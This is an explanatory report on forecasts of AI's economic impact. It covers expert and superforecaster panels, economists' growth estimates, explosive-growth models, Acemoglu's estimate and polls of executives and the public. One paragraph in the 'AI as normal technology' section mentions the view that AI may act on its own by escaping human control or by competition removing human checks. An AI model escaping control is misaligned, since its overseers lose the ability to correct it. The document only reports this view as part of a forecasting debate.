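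The two sides also drew different lessons from the history of technology. Some experts expected AI to have large effects soon because people have adopted it faster than they adopted earlier inventions. An expert on the other side replied that computers took about 25 years to have a large effect, and that the internet took 15 years to produce the web and at least another ten to change people's lives. Another doubted that AI would give ordinary people much they wanted to buy, and asked how it would deliver "better, cheaper healthcare".

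The panelists also disagreed about where AI ranked in 2025. Some already placed it at level 7 or 8 because of its effects on education, energy demand and international politics. Others saw it as an extension of the internet, at level 5 or 6. Two panelists who expected the same amount of change by 2040 could therefore have given different answers.

### The gap between the panel and company leaders

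The panel's median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. Amodei said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. Elon Musk, who runs xAI and Tesla, replied approvingly in August 2025 to a user who predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. By contrast, the median expert expected the number of American white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by the recent trend.

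Murphy and colleagues acknowledged that most of the leaders' claims don't exactly match their survey questions. The closest match is probably Hassabis's prediction of a change ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution. He expects AGI around 2030 and thinks its effects will unfold over a decade, so his forecast runs to about 2040. That is roughly equivalent to reaching level 10 on the panel's scale by the panel's deadline, and the average expert gives that about a one in nine chance.

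So Hassabis's claim, taken as a confident forecast, is far from the panel's average. But few experts can regard its general direction as absurd, since on average they gave more than a one-in-three chance to an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Much of the disagreement is about timing, with Hassabis expecting AGI about 20 years earlier than the panel's median expert. To explain their slower forecasts, some experts pointed to leaders' past mistakes, such as Musk's repeated predictions about self-driving cars, and one argued that major systems take longer than four or five years to change.

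Panelists from industry did not clearly side with the company leaders. Murphy and colleagues compared the four fields on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. With roughly 70 to 120 people in each field, the survey could easily have missed modest differences. Still, its results do not support the idea that technologists expect far more from AI than economists do. The institute has also explored this question in a separate study of economists.

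### Criticism of the survey

The best-known mistake in LEAP concerns another question in the first survey. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then estimated what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" when they looked back at the end of 2030. The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance that experts gave the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal pointed out the mistake, following up on a problem another reader had spotted.

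The answers to those two questions can be quite different. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. She should predict a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Some panelists probably gave their own probability instead, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so, but nobody can now tell which question each person was answering.

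The institute corrected its wording but defended the question. It wants to measure its panelists' accuracy, and in 2030 it can count votes but has no objective way to decide whether progress was "rapid". It also argued that the mistake had little effect on its main findings, and titotal agreed that one faulty question out of 18 did not invalidate the rest.

The mistake does not affect the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, because the institute asked panelists directly for their own probabilities. titotal recommended the same form for the faulty question. However, nobody can ever check the answers, so a panelist who is consistently wrong about AI's importance will never lose points for it.

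The reader who first spotted the problem also argued that even the "slow" scenario was too optimistic, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Such a high starting point could have raised panelists' estimates on both questions. In the first survey, the 2040 question comes straight after these scenarios. Panelists who answered in order had just read about AI agents running film studios and inventing cancer cures, which may have made a large effect by 2040 easier to imagine.

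The answer options may also have influenced the experts. People who are unsure tend to spread their probability across the options offered. Someone who spread it evenly over levels 5 to 10 would give levels 9 and 10 a combined 33%, almost the same as the experts' average in both years. The experts clearly didn't spread theirs evenly, since they gave level 8 three times as much as level 10. But they might have given the top two levels less if the institute had divided the lower levels more finely.

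The institute's summaries can also give a different impression from its full results. Good Judgment, the company that supplied the superforecasters, objected to the summary of a survey published in February 2026 on when AI would beat a forecasting test called ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that "bullish" was the wrong word for the superforecasters' views and that the full report was more nuanced. As with the progress scenarios, the complaint was mainly about how the institute described the answers.

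### The panel's forecasts and what happened next

The institute will never score the question about 2040, but some of the panel's other forecasts can already be compared with what happened. AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and coding than the median expert predicted.

| Subject | Date of survey | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 | Mid-2025 | Best score of 75% by the end of 2030 | 97.6% on the harder tier 4 in September 2026 |
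| Millennium Prize Problems | August–September 2025 | 10% chance that AI helps solve one by the end of 2027, 60% by 2040 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | Best score of 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours during the survey |

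FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. When the panel made its forecast, the best model had solved 19% of the first three tiers, and only 23% of experts expected a model to reach 90% by the end of 2030. The forecast didn't cover tier 4, where some of the more sceptical panelists noted that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of tier 4, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers, more than four years before the panel's date.

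The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that its panel answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, when only one of the problems had been solved. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem capable of such creative work "at all". Another panelist singled out the Riemann hypothesis as especially well suited to AI. It was proved about fourteen months after the survey closed.

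The 10% forecast partly reflected a prize rule unrelated to AI's ability. Many sceptical panelists thought the early dates were impossible because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a prize. But the survey required only credible reports from the institute that somebody had found a solution, and five mathematicians' judgement that AI's part in it was original and important. A month before the Riemann proof, OpenAI had also released a computer-checked proof of half of another problem on the list, about quantum Yang–Mills theory (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

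The coding forecast failed even sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) shortly after the survey closed, the score the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. The test is small, and a reader commenting on the announcement noted that this score meant solving five of 15 problems. But the panelists knew about the test when they made their forecasts, and most still expected progress to take years.

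The panel did better on the length of software tasks, where its forecast covered only eight months. Even so, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, again with an 80% success rate. By December 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though possibly less than 80% of the time.

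One surprise would not show that the panel's judgement was poor, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. These misses are more informative because they were all in the same direction. In earlier work, the institute had also found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three other tests. AI has since improved at forecasting too. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench.

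The panel's experts gave their answers about 2040 in April and May 2026, before AI had reached 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier or helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their average level had already risen by 0.2 over the previous nine months, and many would probably choose higher levels today.

How much higher depends on why the experts chose their original levels. An expert who doubted that AI could do original mathematics was wrong, and may now expect AGI sooner. Someone who thought power supplies, regulation and slow-moving organisations would limit AI's effects has less reason to change their mind, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence of how quickly hospitals or factories can reorganise. Results from tests and proofs also arrive early, while many of the panel's forecasts about jobs, medicines and daily life run to 2030 or 2040. The panel's record so far mostly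 covers the areas where AI has advanced fastest, and its other forecasts could prove more accurate.

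## Economists' forecasts and the arguments behind them

Forecasts of economic growth can be checked against quarterly statistics, unlike ratings of AI on the Technological Richter Scale. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public how AI would affect the United States economy by 2030 and 2050. They collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at companies that build or apply leading models, and 25 researched AI policy.

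### Fast progress, ordinary growth

The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. It had grown by 2.4% a year over the previous five years. Most government and private forecasters expect only about 2% for the late 2020s, so these economists are slightly more optimistic.

The economists' forecasts did not depend on assuming that AI would stall. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030, and economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%. In the rapid scenario, which they gave a 14% probability, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, as cheaply and reliably as people do it. Automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. This scenario is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, so the growth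 forecasts for it are close to forecasts of what AGI would do if somebody built it.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if rapid | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050 if rapid | 80% range, 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
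| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

*Growth figures are medians, in % a year over the five years to each date.*

AI experts expected more growth than economists, but their medians differ by less than two percentage points even in the rapid scenario. The most optimistic members of each group differ more. At least a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more by 2050 in that scenario, whereas the 75th-percentile economist expected 4.5%. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel answered a shorter version of the survey. On the same question, its computer scientists gave a median of 5.5% and its economists 4.0%. Technologists seem to expect more from AGI than economists do, but the typical technologist in these samples is much closer to the economists than to Hassabis.

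Economists who gave reasons most often mentioned slow adoption, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Some thought rapid progress could reduce growth through unrest or catastrophe. One allowed for zero growth because AI might destroy most of human civilisation, so a low growth forecast does not always mean that the forecaster expects AI to matter little. A few of those with the highest forecasts doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure if their forecasts came true.

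The study has obvious weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the participants as "leading economists", but only two of the 69 economists came from the study's list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The survey also prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled the forecasts towards them. Even so, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts that the study's forecasts will remain the best available estimates for some time.

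### The same forecasts by different yardsticks

If progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s instead of 2.5%. That one-point increase is larger than the 0.76-point rise in Britain's trend growth during industrialisation. It is proportionally far smaller, though, because growth would become 1.4 times as fast, compared with 3.8 times in Britain.

The effect on income depends on how long the extra point of growth lasts. By 2050 it would make the American economy 25% larger than in the economists' main forecast. If it lasted 91 years, as long as the British trend from 1822 to 1913, the economy would be about 2.4 times as large as without it. Britain's acceleration only doubled its income per person, compared with staying on the old trend. An economist who expects the extra point to last could therefore fairly call it another Industrial Revolution, though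 another could point out that American growth averaged 4.1% from 1951 to 1973 without anyone calling it that.

The economists' definition of transformative AI requires total factor productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average. Productivity has recently grown by about 1% a year in the United States. In the rapid scenario, the median economist and the median AI expert both expect growth of 2.5% by 2050, just short of the threshold, even though AI outperforms people at most work in that scenario. But at least a quarter of the economists gave 3% or more, and at least a quarter of the AI experts gave 5% or more.

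Working lives would change more noticeably. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with roughly half of that fall due to AI. They expect the share of the labour force in care and service work to rise from 46% to 57%. That 11-point rise would be somewhat smaller than the 15-point fall in agriculture's share of the British workforce between 1759 and 1871, but it would happen in less than a quarter of the time.

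How many economists count as holding the large view also depends on how likely they must think it is. Without assuming any particular scenario, the typical economist gives about a one-in-ten chance that growth will be 5% or higher in the late 2040s. That would be an increase of more than two and a half percentage points, over three times Britain's increase during the Industrial Revolution.

### What economists disagree about

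Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people who expect modest growth simply don't believe that very capable AI is coming. Karger and colleagues tested the idea by splitting the total variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

- 78.7% is individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
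- 16.1% is disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario.
- 4.9% is individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
- 0.3% is disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen.

Economists therefore disagree more than fifty times as much about AI's economic effects as about its abilities. The forecasts for 2050 show the same pattern, with 19.4% for economic effects and 0.3% for abilities. Marginal Revolution quoted a thread that put disagreement about abilities at 5.2%, but nearly all of that figure is economists' own uncertainty.

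The result partly follows from how little growth the economists expect rapid AI progress to add. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its chance from 6.7% to 20% changes a forecast by only about 0.13 points. The same increase would change the forecast by more than 3.5 points for someone who expects the same AI to bring 30% growth. The study had almost nobody like that, so Cunningham could still be right about what separates economists from the heads of AI companies, even if wrong about economists.

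The split also assumes that people who answered for the same scenario imagined the same AI. Each scenario combined software with robots, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents assumed faster progress in one than in the other. They doubt this explains much of the gap, because most of those who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robots.

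### The case for explosive growth

No group's median forecast in the study came near 30% growth a year, roughly ten times the world's current rate, but a serious argument in economics leads to figures of that size. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out a version of it in 2021. He tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the argument and nine objections to it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They thought the odds were about even that AI would automate most work and cause explosive growth by 2100.

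The argument has three premises: AI can replace human labour in nearly all tasks, investors can then accumulate labour as they accumulate machines, and a larger economy funds more research, which produces ideas that make the economy grow further.

Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

output = A × Kᵝ

Here K is everything that investment can add to, A is the level of technology, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Today investment can add machines but not people. If capital's share of income is 0.4, then β is about 0.4, and doubling the number of machines multiplies output by only 1.32. Doubling research effort also raises output, but good ideas get harder to find. On the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use, it eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2 to the power of 0.32, or 1.25. Together the two effects multiply output by 1.65, which is less than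 the doubling of inputs, so investment alone can't keep growth going.

If AI can do people's work, investment can add workers as well, and β could rise to 1. Doubling the inputs then doubles output, and better ideas multiply it by a further 1.25, so output grows 2.5-fold. Each round of investment produces enough output to fund a bigger one, so growth keeps accelerating. This happens whenever β + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means β must be above 0.68.

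Davidson argues that the world economy worked this way for much of history, when extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. The cycle broke around 1900, as richer families began to have fewer children, but AI workers would restart it.

### Bottleneck tasks

The usual objection to the first premise is that some tasks will remain for people, and those tasks will hold back everything else. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls them weak links. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a single seal failed. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody at those desks is 100 million times more productive. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*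 that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for how much this matters. Suppose AI does some tasks in practically unlimited quantities, and people move into the share *f* that remains. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can replace one task's output with more of another's. When σ is zero, no substitution is possible, so each product needs every task in fixed proportions.

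| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 |

*Output after automation, as a multiple of output before.*

Both sides can find support in these numbers. Even if AI does the first tenth of tasks without limit, output rises by at most about a quarter, which is Jones's point about computers. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, so Jones concludes that growth won't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the gains arrive late, but reply that automating tasks at a steady pace would produce extremely fast growth near the end.

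Matching the Industrial Revolution requires much less. By this formula, AI would repeat Britain's 2.5-fold rise in output per person by taking over 60% of tasks if σ is zero, or 37% if σ is 0.5. The real shares would be higher, because the formula assumes that AI's work is almost free and that displaced workers move easily to other tasks. Computing power would also limit how much work AI could do. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

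Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American data to estimate how fast the gains might come. They found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they credit automation with about half of past economic growth.

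Economists' forecasts vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But Jones, a leading sceptic of explosive growth, also has a scenario in which everything improves as rapidly as computer chips have. In that scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At that rate output doubles in under six years, far faster than during the Industrial Revolution. The blogger considers even this too slow and expects growth of at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

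### Building the AI workforce

The second premise, that labour becomes something investors can accumulate, depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu started from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Enough computing power to match that cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. In their model, an economy that invested a fifth of its output, a normal share for a Western country, could then grow by more than 30% a year even if technology never improved.

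The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many calculations the brain performs. If the true number is ten times higher, a worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. But the price of computing power was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots' bodies, and a rush to buy chips would raise their price.

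The supply of land and energy can't grow as fast as the supply of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that people have built on less than 2% of habitable land and use about a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. They estimate that output could grow about a hundredfold before reaching these limits, even with no gains in efficiency. At 30% growth a year, that would take nearly 18 years. Physical limits would therefore end explosive growth, but they don't obviously prevent it from starting. Delays in building power stations and factories are a better objection, and the economists in the 2026 study raised them often.

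Slow adoption could prevent explosive growth by spreading the gains over a longer time. If full automation eventually made the world economy 10,000 times larger, growth would average 30% a year over 35 years, but only 12% a year over 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think delays of 30 to 40 years are about the longest plausible. Their main evidence is other researchers' estimates of how much more computing power full automation would need than the first economically important AI. Those estimates help predict when machines will be able to do the work, but they don't measure how long employers such as hospitals would take to let them do it.

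Governments could also slow adoption by law. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such laws would last, and cite England's bans on exporting its new industrial machines and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and people out of the country from the 1780s onwards, and the government had given up by the 1840s. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because England was eager to use the machines itself and was only trying to keep them from foreigners. A country that feared AI would be restricting its use in the country's own hospitals and courts, which are much easier to inspect than a ship's cargo.

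Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that any one of regulation, physical limits or slow automation would block explosive growth. But several moderately unlikely obstacles can add up to a large chance that at least one blocks it, which is partly why they put the overall odds of explosive growth at only about even. Someone can also reject explosive growth and still expect AGI to be as big as the Industrial Revolution, because an economy that fell short of their threshold could still grow at 12% a year, doubling its output about every six years.

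### Ideas that produce more ideas

The third premise, about research, resembles the argument for an intelligence explosion, on which AI researchers split almost evenly in the AI Impacts surveys. Economists have recently tried to calculate when the feedback between AI and research would be strong enough to make growth explosive.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, added two feedback loops to a model of innovation. Discoveries in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields produced a singularity within six years, meaning that output heads towards infinity by a fixed date. No real economy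 could do that, so the result is best read as showing that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. The paper adds that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation advances quickly enough.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's institute in September, found a much smaller effect over a shorter period. Even in the model's most extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments, and new ideas take time to accumulate. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound.

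In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% by 2030 because AI by then does almost half of today's cognitive work. Output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. In their modest scenario, AI adds just 1.6% to output by 2030. They attach no probabilities to any of their scenarios. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected less from rapid progress than the 32% in the extreme scenario: a 25% gain in output, and not until 2050.

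Some economists have worked on both sides of this debate. Jones, cited here mainly for the weak-links argument, helped write the scenario with 15% growth. Anton Korinek co-wrote both that paper and the singularity paper. Basil Halperin worked on the singularity paper and on the survey in which the median economist expected 3.5% growth. They can use such different numbers without contradicting themselves because a model shows what follows from its assumptions, while a forecast also requires judging how likely those assumptions are.

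### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, produced the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. His formula is short:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

For the first input, he took an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by what workers earn from them. He then assumed that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the second input, he used early experiments in which AI reduced labour costs by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

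*Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains that Acemoglu distinguishes four ways AI could raise productivity. It could automate more tasks, make workers better at the tasks they keep, improve machines that already do a task, or create new tasks. He quantified only the first two. His estimate therefore leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which the largest forecasts depend on.

The forecast depends more on the inputs than on the formula. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. That figure is rough, because the formula works best for small changes. Other economists have used higher inputs or broader models. Karger and colleagues cite estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year from one team and 0.5 to 1.3 from another.

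Acemoglu's forecast covers one decade of AI much like the systems of 2023, so it does not estimate the effect of AGI. A small effect at first also does not rule out a large one later. Crafts estimates that steam added no more than 0.02 percentage points a year to British growth in the sixty years after Watt's patent, which is less than a third of Acemoglu's figure for AI's first decade.

### AI as normal technology

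Narayanan and Kapoor gave the most developed version of the slow-adoption view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Andrew Ng also compared AI to electricity, in 2017, but expected the change within several years. People who agree on the comparison can therefore disagree about how fast the change will come.

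The camps do disagree about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits, workplaces and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and to come especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

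Two people can agree on AI's eventual effect but disagree about how quickly it will happen. Suppose both think AI will make the economy eight times larger, which is what the bottleneck formula gives when people keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is one-third. If that takes ten years, as Hassabis's timetable would suggest, growth from AI alone averages 23% a year. If it takes fifty, growth averages 4.2% a year, slightly above the American average during the post-war boom.

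The camps also disagree about how much control people will keep. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable system does not automatically gain more power, because people decide what it may do. They expect companies to avoid systems they can't control, since such systems would be bad products. They think that as AI takes over other work, a growing share of human jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Many people who expect a level 10 event think AI will act largely on its own, either because it escapes control or because competition pushes companies to remove human checks.

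This affects growth, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's model any task that requires human supervision counts as not automated. They consider a case in which people keep a quarter of tasks because nobody trusts AI to do them alone, and they think it quite plausible that this would prevent explosive growth if σ is one-third. So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about control, if right, also supports their prediction about speed, but both predictions fail if competition pushes people out of these jobs.

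One of their more specific predictions, already close to being tested, was that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because accuracy is limited by the world's unpredictability, not the forecaster's cleverness. By July 2026, AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters. That is consistent with the prediction, but a clear lead for AI would count against it.

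In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. All of them agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that if somebody in the near future built and deployed AI that could do practically everything people can, it would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely to happen so soon. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what developers will build and how quickly people will hand work over to it, and much less about whether such a system would change the world.

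## Surveys of engineers, executives and the public

Most technologists write software, run data centres, manage products or decide which companies to fund, and don't publish AI research or sit on forecasting panels. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of them whether AI, or AGI in particular, will matter as much as fire or the Industrial Revolution, so the evidence about their views is indirect. Pollsters have put similar comparisons to chief executives and the public, but have asked software developers mostly about how they use AI at work.

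### Comparisons with earlier technologies

The accounting firm PwC surveyed more than 1,300 chief executives around the world for the January 2019 Davos meeting and asked them to compare AI with the internet, PES Media (2019) reported. The public relations firm Edelman asked senior technology executives and the public whether AI was leading to a "technological revolution", according to an undated sponsored post on GeekWire.

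The American public has answered two such polls recently. Gallup's *AI* compares AI with five inventions, from the telephone to the smartphone, and is based on interviews from 2–15 June 2025 (Newsmax, 2025, *Gallup Poll*). A year later, the polling company HarrisX asked voters about a new industrial revolution (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). The only poll here that mentioned fire was an informal one that the futurist Frank Diana ran three times on the web (Diana, 2025, *The Evolution Of AI Perception*).

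| Poll | Who answered | Claim | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2019 (PES Media) | Chief executives | AI will have a larger impact than the internet | Nearly two-thirds |
| Edelman, undated (GeekWire) | Senior technology executives; the public | AI is leading to a technological revolution | Nearly 9 in 10 of each group |
| Gallup, June 2025 | US adults | AI will have more impact than robotics; the smartphone; the computer; the internet; the telephone | 66%; 59%; 57%; 56%; 52% |
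| HarrisX, July 2026 (Barrab) | 2,011 registered US voters | AI is the start of a new industrial revolution | 71% |
| Diana, 2021; 2023; 2025 | People who chose to take a web poll | AI will be more impactful than technologies like fire, the printing press, the steam engine and electricity | 40%; 48%; 56% |

All five polls are about the size of AI's effect. Those that compare AI with the internet also put an upper limit on the share of respondents who could expect AI to rival the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who expects that, and who thinks the Industrial Revolution mattered more than the internet, should also say that AI will matter more than the internet. So at most about two-thirds of PwC's chief executives could have expected AI to rival the Industrial Revolution in 2019. The true share could be far lower, because executives who expected AI to matter only slightly more than the internet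 would have given the same answer. Most of the chief executives also ran companies outside the technology industry.

By the same reasoning, at most 56% of American adults expected AI to rival the Industrial Revolution in June 2025, but thirteen months later 71% of voters called it the start of a new industrial revolution. Opinion may have shifted in between, and registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general. If neither explains the gap, at least roughly 15% of Americans apply the phrase "new industrial revolution" to something they think is no bigger than the internet. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040 at 22% on average. A poll of engineers that used "new industrial revolution" without defining it would probably exaggerate their expectations too.

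Edelman's term "technological revolution" is even looser, since many people would also apply it to smartphones. Nearly nine in ten people in both groups agreed, so the question could hardly have shown a difference between technology executives and everyone else.

Diana's question is close to the claim about fire, but the sample is the weakest of the five because people chose to take part and Diana doesn't say how many did. The question also groups four technologies together, so someone who ranks AI above electricity but below fire has no clear answer. Among those who chose "yes" or "no", the share choosing "yes" rose from 61% in 2021 to 79% in 2025, though 29% of all respondents still thought it was too early to tell. Diana agreed with them in a reply to a reader. When another reader named the internet as the most important technology, Diana answered that it "just did not have the same level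 of societal impact" as the four in the poll.

Some people in technology rank AI much lower. The analyst and venture investor Benedict Evans, quoted by the asset manager Robeco, calls it "the biggest thing since the iPhone, but only the biggest thing since the iPhone", which puts it well below electricity.

### Executives and investors

Executives forecast much smaller effects at their own companies than talk of a revolution would suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the February 2026 version of the paper, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

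A gain of 1.4% over three years is about 0.46% a year. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to British productivity growth in its best two decades. These executives expect slightly more annual growth from AI over the next three years than steam delivered at its peak. The boost they expect could be brief, and they were not asked to imagine AGI, but their forecast is compatible with thinking that AI will be as big as the steam engine.

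Executives have overestimated the speed of change before. In PwC's 2019 survey, 85% agreed that AI would dramatically change their business within five years. PwC (2026) found that only 12% of chief executives had seen AI both cut costs and raise revenue. More than half had seen neither in the previous 12 months, according to PwC's full results. The two surveys had different respondents, and a business can change a great deal without becoming more profitable. Still, the results fit the long delays that followed steam and electricity better than the five years executives expected.

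Other surveys of executives measure mood or planning. Boston Consulting Group found that 82% of chief executives were more optimistic about AI than a year earlier, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). An executive could become more optimistic and still expect AI to have only minor uses. Gartner (2026) announced in April that 80% of chief executives expected AI to force their companies to overhaul their operational capabilities. That finding concerns the size of AI's effect, but only within a company, and companies also overhauled their operations for the internet.

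Investors' answers are even harder to interpret. Robocap, a fund manager that invests in AI, commissioned a survey of 100 professional investors, and 96% believed a planned tenfold increase in computing power would produce a breakthrough in what AI can do, according to Family Wealth Report's *Pro Investors Think AI-Induced Growth Booster Is Close*. The sample is small, the sponsor profits from enthusiasm about AI, and such a breakthrough might not transform society.

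Deutsche Bank's clients sound more worried. In a survey about risks for 2026, 57% named a bursting AI bubble as the greatest threat to financial markets, according to The Standard's *AI bubble Fed top investor worries*. But investors can expect a technology to change the world and still think its shares cost too much. Economist Impact's *Exuberance and exposure*, based on a survey of 300 institutional investors, found this combination of long-term conviction and short-term doubt.

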